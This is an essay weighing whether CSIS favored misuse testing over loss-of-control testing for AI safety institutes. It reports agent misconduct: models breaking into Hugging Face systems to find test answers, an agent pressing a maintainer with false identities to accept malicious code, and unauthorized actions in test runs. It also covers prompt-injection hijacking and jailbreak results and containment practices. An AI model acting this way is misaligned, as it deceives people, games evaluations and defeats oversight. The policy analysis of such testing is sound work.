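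This is much more specific than the June commentary's request for "regulatory steps", and more cautious than its tone might suggest. Caroli and Mehta observed that the strictest state proposals had failed, while bills requiring roughly what companies already did had become law. Those bills still covered more dangers than Trump's order. All the American ones included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as cyberattacks, and most included loss of control.

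They found no agreement on whether an outside body should have to test a model. Lawmakers in New York and California removed that requirement before their bills became law, while Illinois kept it. California instead requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, which resembles the price-sticker approach to car safety.

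## Did CSIS favor national-security testing over alignment?

CSIS never advised the US institute to test for national-security risks instead of alignment. But in CSIS's main report on the institutes, published in October 2024, Allen and Adamson's only examples of AI's dangers were of misuse, and they did not mention loss of control. CSIS specialists had written about human extinction the year before, and in 2026 they wrote about AI agents that broke out of their test environments. CSIS therefore gave the least attention to loss of control in 2024, when the US institute was choosing its first tests.

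### What the claim could mean

"Favored" could mean that CSIS ranked national-security testing above alignment testing. An institute that followed such advice would have checked whether models help attackers and ignored how the models themselves behave. The word could also mean only that CSIS wrote more about misuse than about alignment. That is easier to show but matters less, since writers leave subjects out for many reasons.

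The table below lists the risks named in each source, the tests or other measures discussed, and what was left out. Two entries, Allen's interview with Elizabeth Kelly and an August 2026 event, include guests. For the event, the table uses CSIS's *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026) and the list of panel topics that CSIS published with the recording.

| CSIS text or event | Risks named | Tests or other measures | Left out |
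|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS commentary by Frank, July 2023 | extinction; undisclosed AI content in campaigns | technical limits, safety officers, certificates | government tests of models |
| CSIS debrief on the Bletchley summit, November 2023 | misuse, "rogue AI", superintelligence | delegates' confidence in testing | which institute should test for which risk |
| CSIS interview with Kelly, July 2024 | cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, synthetic content | pre-deployment tests, guidance on misuse | loss of control |
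| CSIS report by Allen and Adamson, October 2024 | deepfakes, bioterrorism | common test methods | loss of control, extinction |
| CSIS commentary by Mehta and Williams, June 2026 | cyberattacks, public distrust | unspecified "regulatory steps" | specific tests |
| CSIS event, August 2026 | agents escaping from test environments | incident reporting, liability, government expertise | alignment tests, going by the list of topics |

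Both 2024 entries focus mainly on misuse. But neither Frank nor Allen and Adamson recommended a particular test for misuse or alignment, so they did not rank one above the other for the institute.

### The evidence for the claim

Allen and Adamson wrote that safety institutes give governments the expertise to check advanced models for "risks to public and national security", which they said "can range from deepfakes to the use of AI for bioterrorism". These examples differ widely in severity, but in both a person sets out to do harm and uses a model as a tool. The range does not include harm that an AI system causes without anyone asking for it.

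The report never mentions loss of control or extinction, and it uses "alignment" only in the diplomatic sense, for countries that share values or agree on priorities. Unfamiliarity is an unlikely explanation. Allen's center had written a year earlier that delegates at the Bletchley summit discussed AI that escapes human control, and the report takes its definition of AI safety from that summit's declaration.

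The passage that looks most damaging is in the advice on international summits. Allen and Adamson thought the summits' wider agenda might help "shift the rhetoric around AI safety from 'doom and gloom'" to trust, adoption and innovation, which they called "a far more politically salient message".

This advice was about how to talk about safety, not what to test. It may even suit alignment tests better than misuse tests, since customers have more reason to worry about an agent that ignores their instructions than about one that helps a stranger do harm. If institutes had chosen their tests to build customers' trust, they would probably have spent less time on biological weapons and more on whether agents follow instructions.

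A dislike of gloomy rhetoric doesn't show that CSIS dismissed the worst risks either. In a 2023 commentary, Frank complained about "the cacophony of doomsayers" but also urged Congress to start with the risk of extinction. James Lewis's 2025 remark about "often imaginary" risks was much more dismissive, but he was giving his own opinion of the whole AI Action Plan.

The passage makes it harder to explain loss of control to politicians. An institute seeking money to study whether an AI agent might resist shutdown has to describe something going badly wrong. If its directors have agreed to avoid gloom, they may find it easier to request funding for other work.

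### The evidence against it

Allen and Adamson's definition of safety research is broad enough to include much alignment work, because it covers specification and assurance. An institute that tested whether agents cheat on their tasks, or studied how to detect a hidden goal in a model, would have been doing what CSIS called safety science.

Allen and Adamson's recommendations also left open which specific risks the network's members would test for. They suggested that the members might draw up a comprehensive list, but did not propose what should be on it. If they had wanted to keep alignment off the agenda, they would probably have proposed the list's contents themselves.

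This shows that CSIS allowed for alignment tests, which is much weaker than encouraging them. A small institute is likely to test first for the dangers its supporters mention most often.

Other CSIS authors wrote about the subject more directly. The debrief on Bletchley discussed superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in almost every field. It reported that some experts thought such a system might arrive in the 2020s, while others thought language models could never get there. The delegates seemed "relatively sanguine" about managing the risk through testing and more public insight into how companies handle it. They had little basis for this confidence in November 2023, because the British and American governments had only just announced their institutes and nobody had shown that testing could reliably determine whether a very capable system would stay under control.

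The best evidence against the claim is from August 2026. According to CSIS, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were looking for the answers to a test of their hacking ability. Nobody had told them to do this. Breaking into another company to improve a test score is a specification problem as well as a security problem.

CSIS held a panel on the breach, although it described the subject as "security risks around model development, training, and evaluation". The topics were mostly about what should happen after an agent does something wrong, such as who must report it and who is liable if it commits a crime. One guest, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, called for mandatory incident reporting and the power to investigate serious cases. Mehta also wrote about containment failures that summer, and about loss of control in a comparison of AI bills he co-wrote with Laura Caroli.

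CSIS was discussing loss of control again by 2026, so it had no objection to the subject by then. This is only weak evidence about its priorities in 2024, because agents had already escaped when CSIS returned to the issue, and every AI policy organization in Washington had reason to discuss it.

### What the institutes' tests could detect

The emphasis matters because a model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, as three evaluations by the American and British institutes show.

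The US and UK institutes jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. Later models are far more capable, but the test shows what the institutes were looking for when CSIS wrote its report. The model scored 13 out of 40 on the American hacking challenges, which helps show how useful it would be to a hacker but not what it would do if nobody asked it to hack anything. The model also worked inside a sealed virtual computer, so it had few chances to cause trouble outside the exercise.

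In 2025 CAISI compared R1-0528, an openly available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with leading American models. Some tests checked whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent, as the network's joint test did that year. Agents running on R1-0528 followed the malicious instructions 12 times more often than those running on the American models. When CAISI made harmful requests using a common jailbreaking method, R1-0528 gave harmful answers 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

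The jailbreak result is less important than the hijacking result. Anyone can download R1-0528 and retrain it to refuse less, so its safeguards were never much of an obstacle to a skilled attacker. A hijacked agent, however, can harm a user who has done nothing wrong. Hijacking would fall under robustness in Allen and Adamson's categories because an attacker causes it, although it resembles misalignment in that the agent stops doing what its user wants.

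The British institute's July 2026 results are different because no attacker was involved. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that advanced agents took 19 unauthorized real-world actions across 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

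The conditions were unusually permissive. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures* reports that the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber requests to see the most the models could do. No agent escaped its sandbox. The institute could not establish when the agent that used false identities understood that it was acting in the real world. An agent that thinks it is playing a game is less worrying than one that knows it is deceiving a real person, though both would have put the maintainer at equal risk.

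For these reasons, 10 in 122, or about 8 percent, is not a failure rate for products that people can buy. But at that rate, a small test could easily miss this kind of behavior. If each run had an independent 8.2 percent chance of going wrong, a tester who made ten runs would see no unauthorized action about 43 percent of the time. The tester would need 36 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5 percent. The real runs may have differed in their risk, so these figures are only a guide.

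Suppose, as an invented example, that an institute tests two models in both ways.

| Invented case | Hacking challenges solved | Runs with unauthorized actions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 of 40 | 0 of 122 |
| Model B | 13 of 40 | 10 of 122 |

An institute that ran only the hacking challenges would consider A the more dangerous model because it is better at hacking, and it would be right to worry about a criminal using A. But a company that wanted to leave an agent running overnight on its network should probably choose A, because B is more likely to start hacking without being asked.

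The British institute had set out to do national-security testing by measuring hacking ability, but it also learned about the agents' own conduct. So national-security testing and alignment testing do not always need separate projects. An institute can do both in the same runs if it gives agents room to overstep and records everything they do, including whether they solve the challenge. A simulated internet makes this safer, if it is realistic enough to fool the agents.

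US officials have since distinguished attacks on agents from agents that go wrong on their own. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for companies that train and evaluate advanced agents. They defined a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that undermine the limits on its task or human oversight of it. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies exclude actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions or a deliberately planted backdoor, because somebody did instruct the agent. By this definition, CAISI's hijacking tests of DeepSeek did not test for control incidents. The incident in which an agent pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code would probably count as one.

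### Why CSIS emphasized misuse

There are five plausible explanations for the emphasis in 2024, and only two have direct evidence in what CSIS wrote.

The Washington audience may explain the emphasis on national security. In their "politically salient" remark, Allen and Adamson openly recommended a message partly because politicians would respond to it. They were also writing days before a presidential election, when any supporter of the institute would have wanted arguments that appealed to both parties.

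Other think tanks used a similar argument. CNAS (2025) described risk management as "not a brake on progress but a prerequisite for it", much the same point Allen and Adamson had made using the example of a car's brakes. CNAS also warned against policies based only on speculative fears.

Allen and Adamson seem to have judged their audience correctly. In September 2026, after a summer of escaped AI agents, a reporter asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he answered, adding that he worried about losing to China instead. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz found almost no substantive response in the capital to researchers' calls for a slowdown. But the audience explains the CSIS report's tone better than its complete omission of loss of control, which Allen and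 Adamson could have covered in one calm paragraph without frightening anybody.

Allen and Adamson said they followed the US institute's example in using the term "AI safety" only for the most advanced systems. That is direct evidence that the institute influenced which systems the report considered, but it doesn't show whether the institute also influenced which risks to look for.

The evidence on risks is circumstantial but fairly good. The report reproduces the nine areas in which members of the institute's consortium were to contribute. One covers evaluating potentially harmful capabilities, and another covers secure development, including of dual-use models. The others cover subjects such as digital content, workforce skills and testing environments, and none mentions alignment or loss of control. Kelly had also listed only misuse risks when CSIS interviewed her that July. Allen and Adamson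 relied heavily on the institute's own account of itself, so they could easily have adopted its list of dangers along with its definition. They did not point out what the institute had left out, which is where an outside adviser is most useful.

CSIS's specialty in national security may not explain a focus on weapons and hackers, since CNAS has a similar specialty and wrote about safety research and control. In July 2023 comments to the White House, Fist and Depp (2023) recommended support for technical AI safety research as one way to manage national security risks from AI. After the Hugging Face breach, CNAS warned of a growing imbalance between what AI systems can do and people's ability to "reliably control" them. Frank also wrote about extinction for CSIS itself in July 2023.

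A security remit can therefore cover loss of control as well as misuse. An agent that breaks into a company's network is a national security problem whether or not a foreign government sent it. The remit may explain why CSIS describes such an agent in cybersecurity terms, as a containment failure, and seldom calls it misaligned.

**Corporate funding.** Microsoft supported the 2024 report, and a developer might well prefer a discussion of misuse by customers to one of faults in its own product. There is no direct evidence that Microsoft influenced the choice of risks. The August 2026 event, which was mainly about agents, had only general funding, but one report and one event are weak evidence that funding affected the choice of subject. The breach at Hugging Face is a much simpler explanation for the change.

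Allen and Adamson might have left out loss of control because nobody knew how to test for it. Frank had said something similar in 2023 about ideas for limiting extinction risk. But Allen and Adamson did not give this reason, and they saw open questions as an argument for government research.

The explanation would also rule out testing for misuse, which institutes did without agreed methods. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of a proposed federal framework, objected that loss of control had no agreed evaluation method. It said the same about cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, which governments had been testing for since 2024.

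Hacking tests are still easier to score than tests of whether an agent overstepped its instructions. In a typical hacking challenge, testers hide a piece of text on a computer and the agent either finds it or does not. Overstepping is harder to judge because instructions rarely cover everything. An agent told to fix a program might reasonably email the person who wrote it, and one tester could call that initiative while another called it unauthorized contact. Even after the 2026 incidents, Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control had not kept pace with what AI can do.

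### Was misuse the right place to start?

Supporters of the 2024 approach can reasonably reply that a new institute with little money needed tests that it could run quickly and that politicians would keep funding. Misuse tests met both conditions, and the government had its own experts on weapons and cyberattacks. The results also helped developers. Carvao (2026) reports in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* that CAISI said its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI had uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later fixed. Carvao considered the focus on demonstrable risks more pragmatic than the usual debate about existential threats, though he had warned in 2025 that a purely security-based approach could be too narrow.

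The tests also outlasted the administration that began them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traced CAISI's testing back to the Biden administration and noted that it still focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. When Lutnick removed "safety" from the institute's name in 2025, he told it to keep working on these risks. An institute known mainly for studying whether AI might escape human control would probably have fared worse that year. Allen and Adamson wrote before the election, though, and did not argue that misuse tests would survive a change of government.

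The reply is convincing about where to start, but it does not justify leaving control out of the plan. Tests take years to develop, as the international network's slow progress on methods shows, so an institute that starts only after an accident will not have good ones in time. CSIS could have recommended that one or two of the institute's staff work on control from the beginning, while the institute kept its cyber and biology tests.

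Control also proved politically possible. The October 2026 practices came from the Trump administration, and NIST presented them as progress on a recommendation in the AI Action Plan. The institute, renamed again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), wrote them with the NSA and CISA. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the administration had told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Officials who would not have funded a study of human extinction were willing to publish advice on rule-breaking agents when it was framed as incident response.

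The advice is that developers should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their security "frequently", and should be able to stop an agent quickly. They should restrict the ways an agent could keep itself running, such as copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the model). They should start or resume a training run only when the company's leaders are satisfied with the precautions. ExecutiveGov reported that the practices drew partly on the institute's experience running secure tests on frontier models. This supports the case for starting with misuse, because the institute learned from those tests how to handle dangerous agents.

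But the practices cover preparing for and responding to incidents, and do not give an institute a way to measure how likely a model is to cause one. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to update NIST's main guide to computer security incidents, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. NIST also wants companies that build and evaluate highly capable agents to discuss monitoring and containment in a group within its consortium. Those companies have the best data on how often their agents overstep. If they are willing to share it, the group could help the institute develop a proper test.
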